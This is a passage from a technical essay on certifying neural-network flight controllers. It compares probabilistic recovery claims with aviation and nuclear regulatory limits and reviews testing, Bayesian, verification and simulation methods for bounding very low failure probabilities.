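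The limit on recovered excursions, one in 100,000 approaches, may be the harder one to meet in practice. If gusts alone push the aircraft past 10 m once in 1,000 approaches, the claim is false however reliably the controller recovers. The applicant could widen the soft limit to 15 m, but the margin would shrink to 25 m and the deadline to three steps. Or it could add an intermediate limit at 20 m and argue that recovered excursions inside it are minor, which would allow one in 1,000 approaches. But recovery could then fail in at most one excursion in a million, instead of one in 10,000.

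This reasoning assumes that the aircraft drifts outward at 5 m per second at most. A stronger gust or a jammed control surface could push it outward faster, and it might then cross the hard limit before the deadline expires. The claim therefore has to keep the limit on crossing 40 m as a separate line, with its own evidence that faster drift is rare enough or that the aircraft can survive it.

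## Comparing the claim with rules that already tolerate timed excursions

Under the claim for the approach controller, the aircraft may go outside its soft limit as long as it returns within four steps. Regulators already accept several similar arrangements. An aircraft may stray from its route for part of a flight, an airliner may carry passengers with a known fault in an engine control, and a reactor may run for three days with an emergency generator out of service. Each permission comes with conditions, which indicate what a regulator would want before allowing a learned controller similar freedom.

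### Keeping to a route 95% of the time

Required navigation performance (RNP) is a standard for how closely an aircraft must follow its route. An RNP value of 0.3 sets the limit at 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) to either side of the route. Under the FAA's *Performance-Based Navigation (PBN) and Area Navigation (RNAV)*, an aircraft must achieve the specified accuracy for 95% of the flight time, so on a one-hour flight it could be outside the limit for three minutes. The FAA also requires RNP equipment to monitor its own performance and notify the pilot when the aircraft is not meeting the standard.

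An earlier international text, the *Manual on Required Navigation Performance (RNP)*, applied the 95% figure to "any portion of any single flight", so an airline could not offset one badly lost aircraft with 19 accurate ones. The figure would be a weak guarantee if an airline could average it over many flights, as Bhardwaj's $p$ averages over sessions.

The figure also doesn't limit how large the aircraft's error may be during the other 5%. The current manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) therefore requires the equipment, alone or together with the pilot, to raise an alert if the chance of an error greater than twice the RNP value exceeds one in 100,000. If errors follow a normal distribution, an aircraft that only just meets the 95% requirement would exceed this limit, because its chance of such an error is about nine in 100,000.

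Neither number limits how long an excursion lasts, though FAA advice to crews comes closer. On RNP routes, crews should normally stay within half the RNP value, but brief overshoots up to the full value are acceptable during and just after turns. Like the approach claim, this advice has a soft limit, an outer limit and an expected return, but it gives no figure for "brief". If the equipment raises an alert during an approach, the crew must abandon the approach unless they can see the runway.

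### A deadline for the warning

For satellite navigation, ICAO sets three figures for each phase of flight. The *alert limit* is the largest position error acceptable without a warning. The *time to alert* is the longest permitted delay, in seconds, before the warning. The *integrity risk* is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit and the crew gets no warning in time.

For flight over land between airports, the horizontal alert limit is 3.7 km, the time to alert is five minutes and the integrity risk is $10^{-7}$ per hour. For a Category I approach, in which the pilots must see the runway by about 60 m above the ground, the alert limit is 40 m horizontally and between 10 and 35 m vertically. The time to alert is six seconds, and the integrity risk is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach.

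A receiver cannot measure its own error because its true position is unknown, so it calculates a protection level, a distance that the error should exceed only with the permitted probability. The calculation uses the positions of the satellites and, on precision approaches, error estimates from ground stations. The stations' own positions are known exactly, so they can also detect a faulty satellite and broadcast a warning. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the receiver warns the crew not to rely on the position.

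The time to alert is therefore a deadline for warning the crew, not for recovery. After six seconds the position may be as wrong as before, but the crew knows about it and can go around. Using six seconds as the value of $k$ would be a serious mistake. In the approach example, a warning that took the full six seconds could arrive just as the aircraft reached 40 m.

### Statistics for automatic landing

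For landings in very low visibility, the FAA accepts a statistical argument about where the aircraft touches down. The figures are in the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, an advisory circular that replaces the older AC 120-28D together with a companion circular on operations. In fault-free conditions, each of these outcomes may have a probability of at most $10^{-6}$ per landing:

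- The aircraft touches down less than 60 m past the runway threshold.
- It touches down more than 823 m past the threshold.
- Its outboard landing gear is more than 21.3 m from the centreline, on a runway about 45 m wide.
- It descends fast enough to reach the structural limit load.

The sideways limit leaves the outboard tyre about 1.5 m inside the runway edge, so an aircraft that slightly exceeds the limit is still on the runway. This margin helps explain why the FAA can accept a thousand times higher probability of exceeding the limit than of a catastrophic failure condition.

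An applicant shows compliance through flight tests, or through simulations supported by flight tests. The simulated landings vary the wind, the aircraft's weight and balance, the runway slope and the navigation signals according to how often each value occurs in reality. The number of supporting flights can be small. The FAA considers the simulation validated for a wind limit if at least four real landings take place at 80% or more of that limit and the applicant has made its best effort to reach the full value. For a new system that guides a pilot instead of landing automatically, the FAA typically expects at least 1,000 simulated landings and 100 real ones.

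A hundred landings cannot directly support a probability of one in a million. They help only if the simulation reproduces the rare, large errors as well as the ordinary ones. Suppose the landing gear extends 5 m to each side, so that the middle of the aircraft may be up to 16.3 m from the centreline. If sideways errors are normally distributed, their standard deviation must be at most about 3.3 m. Now suppose that one landing in 10,000 has some unusual cause that triples the standard deviation. About a tenth of those landings exceed the limit, which adds $10^{-5}$ to the probability of exceeding it and brings the total to roughly ten times the permitted value. A programme of 100 test landings would have a 99% chance of including no landing with the unusual cause.

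The FAA is stricter about faults than about scatter. If a satellite fault corrupts the guidance and the monitors miss it, the probability that the landing exceeds similar limits must be at most $10^{-5}$. The applicant may take credit for the probability that a monitor detects the fault, but may not multiply by the probability that the fault occurs. Failure to detect and announce a malfunction that prevents a safe landing or go-around must be extremely improbable. The applicant also cannot lower its figures by counting landings that pilots make without the system.

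Touchdown has no recovery deadline, since the aircraft either lands in the right place or does not. The rules for the rollout along the runway come closer to timed recovery, because they require the system to correct sideways movement promptly and return to the centreline in a "smooth, timely, and predictable manner". They allow minor overshoots but not sustained oscillations. This would exclude a controller that repeatedly left its soft limit and came back for a single step, behaviour that (p, δ, k)-satisfaction permits.

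### Flying with a known engine-control fault

A computer with two redundant channels controls the thrust of a typical airliner engine. Time-limited dispatch lets an airline keep flying the aircraft for a set time after the computer reports certain faults, such as the loss of a sensor in one channel.

The main numerical limit covers loss of thrust control, which includes being unable to vary thrust between idle and 90% of the maximum. The FAA's *Guidance Material For 14 CFR § 33.28, Engine Control Systems* (2014) allows at most one such event per 100,000 engine flight hours on turbine engines. The analysis must include both detected and undetected faults. How long an airline may postpone repairing a fault depends on the rate at which the engine would lose thrust control with that fault present. According to *Time-Limited Dispatch*, a research summary from the University of Nottingham, the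 airline gets a long interval if the rate is below 75 events per million hours and a short one if it is from 75 to 100. Above 100, the aircraft may not leave.

An engine with a fault can exceed the limit of ten events per million hours because the limit applies to an average over time. If the engine spends a share $w_i$ of its flight time in condition $i$, where the rate is $\lambda_i$, then

$$\text{average rate} = \sum_i w_i \lambda_i.$$

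Suppose the rate is 4 per million hours with everything working, 60 with a minor fault and 90 with a more serious one. If the engine spends 97% of its time fault-free, 2% with the minor fault and 1% with the serious one, the average is about 6 per million hours and the engine complies. If slow repairs raise the minor fault's share from 2% to 10%, the average rises to about 10.5 and the engine no longer complies. The repair deadline therefore enters the calculation of total risk. Under (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, however, a developer can choose $k$ without considering how often excursions occur.

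European rules use the same average and add conditions for each fault that an airline may fly with. Under CS-E 1030, as worded in EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 03-2005*, the engine must still accelerate, start and relight in flight as required, something must signal the fault, and one further failure in the control system must not have a hazardous effect. The document gives 125 flight hours as the short interval for new applications, though EASA acknowledged that it had accepted longer intervals, such as 300 hours, when the applicant justified them.

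SAE International's *Guidelines for Time-Limited-Dispatch (TLD) Analysis for Electronic Engine Control Systems* (2018) describes this method as suitable for other equipment, including thrust reversers, propeller controls and overspeed protection. None of these examples is a learned system.

### Limiting conditions for operation in reactors

In the United States, section 50.36 of the NRC's regulations requires every reactor to have technical specifications, a set of operating limits attached to its licence. These include close equivalents of hard and soft limits. A *safety limit* protects the barriers that contain radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's permission. A *limiting condition for operation* is the lowest level of equipment or performance that safe operation requires. If the plant fails to meet one, the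 operator must shut the reactor down or follow the remedial action in the specifications until the plant meets the condition again.

The remedial actions have deadlines, called completion times. In the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse pressurised-water reactors, operators have two hours to correct coolant pressure, temperature or flow that has gone outside its operating limits. If they fail, they must reduce the reactor to 5% power or less within the next six hours. If one emergency diesel generator stops working, they have 72 hours to repair it. If they don't repair it in time, they have six more hours to shut the reactor down.

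The coolant example is probably the closest existing equivalent to the approach claim. A measured quantity leaves its permitted range, people have a fixed time to bring it back, and a fixed action follows if they don't. But the completion time starts when operators discover the problem, whereas Bhardwaj's $k$ starts when the violation begins. The specifications require a check of these coolant values every 12 hours. If no alarm sounded and nobody noticed the displays, an excursion could last 14 hours without anyone missing the two-hour deadline.

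Limiting conditions do not include a probability. Nothing in the two-hour rule limits how often the pressure may go out of range, and the usual completion times rest largely on engineering judgement. Probability comes in when a plant owner wants more time. The owner calculates how much the equipment's absence adds to the risk of core damage:

$$\text{added probability} = (\text{frequency without the equipment} - \text{normal frequency}) \times \text{time without it}.$$

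Under the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.177, an owner who wants a permanently longer completion time should keep the added probability of core damage below $10^{-6}$ each time operators use the longer time. If losing a generator raises the core damage frequency by $2 \times 10^{-4}$ a year, the generator can be out of service for about 1.8 days at a time.

The NRC also lets some plants recalculate the completion time for each outage, up to 30 days. The limit on the added probability is then $10^{-5}$, and operators must start taking precautions at $10^{-6}$. In the same example, the $10^{-5}$ limit allows about 18 days. If a pump also fails on the ninth day and the increase in frequency becomes $8 \times 10^{-4}$ a year, operators have already used about half the allowance, and the rest will last 2.3 days. The owner must also check periodically that repeated use does not push the plant's total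 risk too high.

### The rules side by side

The table compares these rules with the three parameters of Bhardwaj's claim. The match is loose in places because $\delta$ is a fraction of constraints, whereas most regulators use a distance or an equipment state.

| Rule | Permitted deviation (compare $\delta$) | Probability (compare $p$) | Deadline (compare $k$) | Action | Who or what detects it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
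| RNP 0.3 | Beyond 556 m from the route | 5% of flight time; alert if the chance of being beyond 1,112 m exceeds $10^{-5}$ | None | Abandon the approach after an alert, unless the runway is in sight | Navigation equipment and crew |
| Satellite navigation, Category I approach | Position error above 40 m horizontally, or 10–35 m vertically | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach without a timely warning | 6 seconds, for the warning | Go around, unless the runway is in sight | Ground stations and receiver |
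| Automatic landing | Touchdown outside the permitted area | $10^{-6}$ per landing for each boundary | None | Go around or land manually if the system gives a warning | Aircraft and ground monitors |
| Time-limited dispatch | Known fault in the engine control | On average, one loss of thrust control per 100,000 engine hours | For example, 125 flight hours | Repair, or keep the aircraft on the ground | Engine control |
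| Reactor coolant values | Pressure, temperature or flow out of range | None | 2 hours from discovery | Reduce power to 5% or less within 6 hours | Instruments and operators |
| Reactor emergency generator | One generator out of service | None | 72 hours from discovery | Shut down within 6 hours | Operators, through alarms and tests |
| Risk-informed completion time | Equipment out of service | At most $10^{-5}$ added probability of core damage | Calculated, up to 30 days | Shut down | Operators |

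No row in the table combines a recovery deadline with a probability of recovery the way Bhardwaj's soft condition does. The last four rows set deadlines for restoring something, but they either give no probability or give the probability of harm in the meantime. Regulators evidently accept excursions with deadlines, but the table contains no precedent for accepting "it returns within $k$ steps with probability $p$" as the whole safety argument.

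### What regulators get in return

All these permissions depend on the excursion doing limited harm. The airliner with a faulty engine channel still has another channel and usually another engine. The FAA warns engine applicants that a single failure causing high thrust with no response to the throttle may be catastrophic on some aircraft, which could then be certified only with a modified control or a separate protective system. Similarly, the approach claim is reasonable between 10 and 40 m only because nothing dangerous happens there.

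Regulators also include failed detection in the risk. The clearest case is satellite navigation, where the integrity risk is the probability of a large error without a timely warning. Bhardwaj's definition assumes that somebody can tell whether the system is compliant, so an applicant seeking to certify a learned controller would need a separate figure for excursions that the monitor misses.

When the deadline passes, the crew or operators take an action chosen in advance, such as going around, grounding the aircraft or shutting the reactor down. They rarely give the same system more time. (p, δ, k)-satisfaction gives the probability of meeting the deadline but doesn't specify what happens if the system misses it. For the approach controller, an applicant could specify that a backup controller takes over at the fourth step and keeps control for the rest of the approach.

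The remaining condition is a limit on the total risk from all excursions, including those that end on time. The engine-control average limits this total directly. For a control with a less capable backup mode, the FAA also accepts transfers to the backup if they happen less than once in 20,000 engine flight hours, and expects the applicant to support its calculated rate with data from tests or similar equipment. The approach claim's illustrative limit on recovered excursions, $10^{-5}$ per flight hour, is five times stricter than the FAA's limit on transfers. An applicant might reasonably ask for a looser limit if the backup is good enough.

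### Errors that nobody has characterised

An authority could accept all this and still refuse to treat a learned controller the same way. The existing rules cover equipment faults that engineers understand and errors whose distribution they have measured. Engineers know how a sensor fails, how often, and what the engine does afterwards. A network may leave its soft limit because of a combination of light, rain and runway markings that nobody has thought of, so there may be no measured rate to include in the average.

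The engine rules support this objection. The FAA leaves software errors out of the loss-of-thrust calculation, as it does in the hourly calculation for whole aircraft. An engine manufacturer therefore cannot use time-limited dispatch to excuse a control program that commands the wrong thrust once in 200,000 hours. EASA also wants service experience before it treats an engine control as mature. After a comment from Rolls-Royce, it reduced the amount it wanted, but only from 1,000,000 to 250,000 engine flight hours, and the first learned controller would start with none.

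Another difference is that replacing a failed sensor returns the risk to its normal level, while a network that brings the aircraft back inside its soft limit still has the weakness that caused the excursion. A related question arises when a reactor's diesel generator fails. Under the standard specifications, operators have 24 hours to establish that the other generator does not have the same problem, or to test it. With two copies of one network, the second always has the same problem as the first.

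But regulators have sometimes allowed for an error before they understood its cause. Charged particles in the upper atmosphere delay satellite signals, and the delay normally differs by only a few millimetres between places a kilometre apart. During a magnetic storm on 20 November 2003, engineers recorded differences of about 40 cm per kilometre over Ohio. A ground station some distance from an aircraft could not correct for such a difference and might not detect it.

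Designers of landing systems responded by assuming the largest plausible error and making their receivers reject satellite arrangements that would magnify it too much. The FAA now requires applicants to simulate the worst undetected errors and to show that any that are not extremely improbable still allow a safe landing or go-around. This approach requires a credible limit on the size of the error, but not exact knowledge of how often such storms occur.

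An applicant could try the same approach with a learned controller. It may be impossible to list everything that could make the network err, but the bank-angle filter described earlier would still limit how sharply the network can turn the aircraft. That limit and a limit on the wind could together justify a figure such as the 5 m per second drift in the example. The recovery deadline then follows from the distance and speed, whatever caused the excursion.

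The filter does not help with detection. In the earlier glare example, if the monitor uses the same camera as the network, the aircraft flies steadily 15 m from the correct path while the monitor calculates a deviation of zero. The monitor therefore detects no excursion, and the four-step deadline never expires.

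## Gathering evidence for the failure probability

The claim for the approach controller sets limits between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, and the applicant must show that the controller meets them. The applicant can test the controller and count failures, or analyse it mathematically. Test results are easy to explain to an assessor, but the number of trials needed grows quickly as the limit gets stricter. Analysis can support much smaller probabilities, but only if the assessor accepts the aircraft model it uses.

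### How many failure-free tests are enough

The earlier bound of about 0.3% from 1,000 clean approaches, at 95% confidence, is one case of a general rule. If the controller fails on each approach with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $n$ approaches without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ at which this equals 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

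At 99% confidence, $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ replaces the 3. The same formula applies to hours of continuous operation if the failure rate is constant.

The table applies it to the four aviation limits, assuming a test programme of ten aircraft that each fly 20 approaches a day. It counts one approach as one flight hour, following the FAA's convention.

| Class | Limit | Clean approaches needed (95%) | Time for ten aircraft |
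| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | 15 days |
| Major | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 4 years |
| Hazardous | $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 410 years |
| Catastrophic | $10^{-9}$ | 3 billion | 41,000 years |

For a controller that runs throughout the flight, the last row corresponds to 3 billion failure-free hours, 50 times as many as the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft would fly in its lifetime.

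A reactor protection system is much easier to test. The lowest failure probability that nuclear standards allow anyone to claim for a single software system is about $10^{-4}$ per demand. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free demands, or 32 days of testing at one simulated demand per minute.

These figures assume a test with no failures. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the tester would need 4.7 billion approaches instead of 3 billion. A controller that only just meets the limit will probably not pass, because the test is designed to give it a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. A controller would need a true failure probability about 28 times lower than the limit to have a 90% chance of passing.

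### The 1993 case against testing for very low rates

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with probability $10^{-9}$ in a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait $10^{10}$ hours on average, or over a million years, for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years, but they noted that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

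They also examined reliability growth models, a popular shortcut. Developers normally fix each bug they find, and these models extend the resulting trend to predict how reliable the program has become. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. The mission target, at ten inputs a second, was $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last of these would take 340,000 years to appear.

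Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained why testing software brings diminishing returns. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. In the test data they analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

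They preferred to treat the question as one of belief. An assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. For an assessor who starts with no opinion at all, they derived a simple rule. After $t_0$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An assessor who wants an even chance that it will run for a billion hours without failure must first observe it doing so for a billion hours.

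A good development process doesn't fill the gap either. If a company's method has produced a sufficiently reliable product $n$ times out of $n$, and the assessor had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. Ten successes give about 92%, which is a long way from certainty about a single new controller. (The standards have absorbed some of this. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its strictest level but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.)

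Computing has become much cheaper since 1993, which weakens part of the argument. Butler and Finelli themselves calculated that a system that receives one input a month, each testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Similar reasoning applies to an approach, which is also short. Suppose it lasts three minutes and a simulator runs it 1,000 times faster than real time. Then 1,000 computers could fly 3 billion approaches in about six days. But this would only bound the failure probability in the simulator. If the simulator gets glare wrong on one approach in a million, the tests don't measure how often the system would really fail on those approaches, and these failures alone could push the true probability above $10^{-9}$.

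### How much prior confidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini's rule is harsh because it assumes an assessor with no prior opinion. Real assessors have reviewed the design, but few could justify a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure probability is below $10^{-4}$". The method then finds the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

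Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved this for software that has handled $k$ demands and must handle another $m$ without failure. In the simplest case of their result, the assessor has confidence $c$ that the software will never fail and no opinion about how often it fails otherwise. The worst-case chance $\phi$ of surviving the next $m$ demands, after $k$ clean ones, satisfies

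$$\phi = \frac{c + (1-c)(1-y)^{k+m}}{c + (1-c)(1-y)^{k}} = (1-y)^m\,\frac{k+m}{k}.$$

Here $y$ is the worst-case failure probability for the software, low enough for it to pass the test but high enough to cause failures in service.

The hypothetical fleet makes 24 million approaches in its life. A failure probability of exactly $10^{-9}$ per approach would give it a 97.6% chance of never having a catastrophic failure. With $c = 0.9$ and $m = 24$ million, the formula gives:

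| Clean test approaches | Worst-case chance that the fleet has no failure |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| 24,000 | 90.1% |
| 2.4 million | 92.7% |
| 24 million | 97.4% |
| 28 million | 97.6% |

An assessor with no prior opinion would need far more clean approaches. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule, after 24 million clean approaches the fleet has only an even chance of getting through the next 24 million without a failure. With 90% prior confidence that the controller never fails, 28 million clean approaches are enough to meet the fleet-level target, about a hundredth of the 3 billion in the earlier table. Most of this improvement comes from the high prior confidence. If the assessor is only 50% confident that the controller never fails, 24 million clean approaches give an 83% chance of getting through the next 24 million.

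The argument therefore depends on how the assessor justifies the 90% confidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposes to derive such confidence from the standards to which developers built the software, since more assurance work makes it more probable that no fault remains. This is plausible for a short, carefully reviewed program. A network that misreads one image in a thousand plainly has faults, so for a learned controller the assessor would have to believe the narrower claim that none of those misreadings ever takes the aircraft past 40 m. I know of no accepted way to justify 90% confidence in that claim from the development records alone, though a mathematical proof about the whole system might justify it.

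### What makes a clean record worth less

The bound of $3/n$ assumes that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replaced this assumption with a model in which failures can cluster. The software fails on any one demand with probability $x$, but immediately after a failure it fails again with probability $\lambda$. The chance of $n$ clean demands is then

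$$(1-x)\left(1 - \frac{(1-\lambda)x}{1-x}\right)^{n-1}.$$

When $\lambda = x$, the demands are independent and this reduces to $(1-x)^n$. Software that fails once in 10,000 demands then has a 1% chance of passing the 46,000-demand test. With $\lambda = 0.9$, its failures come in runs of about ten, and its chance of passing rises to 63%. The test then provides only as much evidence as about 4,600 independent demands. When $\lambda = 1$, it provides only as much evidence as a single demand.

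Salako and Zhao's method lets the assessor leave $\lambda$ unknown and instead state how probable it is that outcomes are positively or negatively correlated. The method then returns the lowest confidence consistent with those probabilities. They conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The assumption is most reasonable when demands are rare and the system resets between them, as in a reactor trip. It is much less reasonable for an approach controller, which makes successive decisions in the same light, so a tester should count whole approaches rather than individual decisions. Even whole approaches can share so many conditions that 50 of them, flown to one runway on one sunny afternoon, are closer to one independent trial than to 50.

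The tester must also generate each test case with the same probability as it has in real operation, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains. Suppose the controller fails on one approach in 1,000 in a certain kind of haze, and never otherwise. If the haze occurs on one approach in a million, the failure probability is $10^{-9}$ per approach. On a new route where the haze occurs on one approach in 1,000, it is $10^{-6}$. Littlewood and Strigini warned that testers had no way to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another.

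Retraining a network resets its count of failure-free operation. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so the only way to trust a fix is to run the program for a long time afterwards. While a programmer's fix changes a few known lines, retraining can change every weight in the network, including those it relied on in situations it used to get right.

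Developers can also invalidate the statistics by testing many versions and submitting the one that passes. If 20 versions each have a failure probability exactly at the bound, each has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, and the chance that at least one does so is 64%. An assessor should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested and request a fresh test of the final one.

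### Proofs that cover every encounter

Analysis examines the network itself. A network verification tool takes a range of inputs, such as every encounter in which another aircraft is 2 to 3 km away, and calculates limits on what the network can output for any input in that range, including inputs that no test has tried.

On its own, this shows only what the network commands at one instant. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, combined it with reachability analysis, which tracks every position the aircraft could reach, second by second. They used simplified networks inspired by the ACAS X family. The system is safe if no path leads to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 152 m horizontally and 30 m vertically. They proved safety for networks that command climbs and descents and for networks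 that command turns, and they could allow for pilot delay and sensor error. Clavière and colleagues tracked the aircraft continuously instead of once a second, but assumed that the other aircraft holds its heading and speed.

The answer is yes or no, and it holds only while both aircraft respect the assumed limits on how hard they accelerate or turn. When Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed those limits far enough, some encounters became potentially unsafe. An assessor can still get a probability out of such a proof:

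$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \Pr(\text{an assumption does not hold}).$$

If another aircraft manoeuvres harder than the proof assumes in one encounter in 10,000, the lowest failure probability the proof can support is $10^{-4}$ per encounter. The applicant no longer has to measure how often the network errs, but still has to measure how often pilots, winds and sensors fall outside the model, for which aviation has data.

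Littlewood and Strigini's more general objection to proofs was that they apply only to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. A proof may contain a mistake, and even a correct one does not cover differences between the description and the real aircraft.

### Adding probabilities to the proof

Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, dealt with the yes-or-no limitation. Under a strict proof, a system is unsafe if a collision is possible at all, however improbable. They calculated an upper bound on how probable it is. The method has three steps:

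1. Divide all possible encounters into cells, each covering a small range of heights, climb rates and times. Run a verification tool on each cell to find every command the network could give there. If it could give more than one, split the cell and try again.
2. Assign probabilities to how the aircraft move after each command. In their model, the other aircraft is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or do neither. The aircraft with the network usually obeys its last command, but 20% of the time it accelerates the opposite way.
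3. Work backwards from the collision. Cells that contain a near mid-air collision get probability 1. Every other cell $c$ gets the worst result over the commands $A_c$ that the network might give in it:

$$P(c) = \max_{a \in A_c} \sum_{c'} T(c' \mid c, a)\, P(c').$$

$T(c' \mid c,a)$ is the probability of moving to cell $c'$. Whenever a cell could lead to several others, the method assumes it leads to the worst one. Every approximation therefore raises the computed failure probability, so the result is a true upper bound if the model of the aircraft is right.

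The first attempt gave a bound of 1, which is useless. The cells were too coarse, and the pessimism of each step built up over the 40 seconds of an encounter. Splitting the cells further wherever the estimates varied most brought the bound down:

| Case, 40 seconds before the paths cross | Upper bound on near mid-air collision |
| --- | --- |
| Simplified model, coarse cells | 1.0 |
| Simplified model, 12 million cells | 0.0268 |
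| Full model, both aircraft level | 0.0473 |
| Full model, worst starting state | 0.0605 |

The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expected that more computing would tighten it. (In the simplified model, the other aircraft descends at a fixed 27 m per second.)

These are probabilities per encounter, so comparing them with an hourly limit requires an encounter rate. If a near mid-air collision counted as catastrophic, a bound of 0.0605 would meet a limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour only if such encounters happened at most once in 60 million hours, or about once in the life of the whole hypothetical fleet. Much of the probability comes from the assumed pilot, who does the opposite of what the system commands one time in five. Katz and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the lookup table that the networks imitate and got only slightly lower results,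 so the network's own errors seem to add little.

The method suits networks with a few numerical inputs, such as the four used here. The number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Katz and colleagues say the method will not scale to images. It therefore cannot yet handle a camera-based approach controller unless another component first reduces the image to a few numbers. Someone would then have to show that this component is reliable.

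### Barrier bounds

Another kind of proof avoids cells. A stochastic barrier is a score $B$ for every state of the aircraft. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the aircraft is beyond the hard limit. Suppose the score starts at no more than $\eta$, and that from any state within the limit its expected value rises by at most $c$ in one step. Then

$$\Pr(\text{aircraft crosses the hard limit within } N \text{ steps}) \le \eta + cN.$$

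This bound can be proved by ending each run when the aircraft crosses the limit, or after $N$ steps if it hasn't crossed by then. The average score at the end of the runs is at most $\eta + cN$. Every run that crossed has a score of at least 1, and no run has a negative score, so the share of runs that crossed can't exceed the average score and is therefore also at most $\eta + cN$.

A toy version of the approach shows how much the choice of score matters. Let $y$ be the distance from the path, and suppose that every second the controller halves it and gusts then add a random shift, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 m. With the score $B = (y/40)^2$, the expected rise is at most $1/1600$ per step. If the aircraft starts on the path, the bound for a three-minute approach is

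$$0 + 180 \times \frac{1}{1600} \approx 0.11.$$

With the score $B = e^{0.3(y^2 - 1600)}$, the same aircraft in the same wind gets a bound of about $10^{-206}$.

Both bounds are correct. The first is weak because the squared distance differs too little between ordinary scatter and disaster. The second is absurd for a real aircraft because it relies on the normal distribution at distances where nobody has any data. If one approach in ten million meets a gust that throws the aircraft 50 m sideways, the real probability is $10^{-7}$, which is 199 orders of magnitude larger than the second bound. A barrier can thus meet any target on paper, so the assessor should focus on the assumed noise.

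For a learned controller, we must also prove my earlier assumption that it halves the distance from every state. This again requires network verification, which has the same difficulty with image inputs.

### Simulating rare failures and ranking errors

Rare-event simulation needs fewer approaches because it concentrates on the dangerous ones. In splitting, the analyst sets a series of thresholds between the path and the hard limit. Each time a simulated aircraft gets past a threshold, the analyst copies it and continues from there. The failure probability is the product of the chances of getting from each threshold to the next. With nine stages and a one-in-ten chance of completing each, the product is $10^{-9}$. With 10,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard error of roughly 9%. Ordinary simulation would need about 120 billion approaches for the same precision.

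This works when aircraft reach the hard limit by drifting through the thresholds, but it can fail badly when the cause of failure is present from the start. Suppose one approach in ten million has a kind of glare that always makes the network steer off the runway, which alone adds $10^{-7}$ to the failure probability. The first 10,000 runs have one chance in 1,000 of including such an approach. If they don't, every later copy comes from an approach without glare, and the analyst gets a steady, precise estimate that is too low by a factor of 100.

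Importance sampling handles this case better. The analyst simulates the glare in, say, half of the runs and weights the results to match its true frequency. But the analyst has to suspect beforehand that glare causes failures and know how often it occurs. Both techniques produce estimates with error margins, and neither can find a condition that the simulator leaves out.

Conformal prediction asks less of the analyst. Run $n$ approaches and record the largest distance from the path in each. If the next approach is interchangeable with those, in the sense that any order of the $n+1$ was equally likely, then the chance that it has the largest distance of all is at most

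$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If the worst distance in 999 approaches is 22 m, the probability that the next approach exceeds 22 m is at most one in 1,000. The tester needs no model of the network or the wind, and gets a distance as well as a pass result.

Conformal prediction is convenient, but the sample size it needs grows as one over the error rate, so a rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about a billion approaches. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of 999 approaches the tester might have drawn. A tester who wants 95% confidence that it holds for the particular set drawn needs three times as many approaches, the same number that the $3/n$ bound requires.

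### Levy and Perl's proposed certificate

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a certificate for neural networks based on the aviation target. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the network must withstand. The developer then uses two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability without looking inside the network. The network passes if this bound is below the acceptable probability. Separating the political decision from the technical calculation is a good idea because it forces the authority to set the limit before the results come in.

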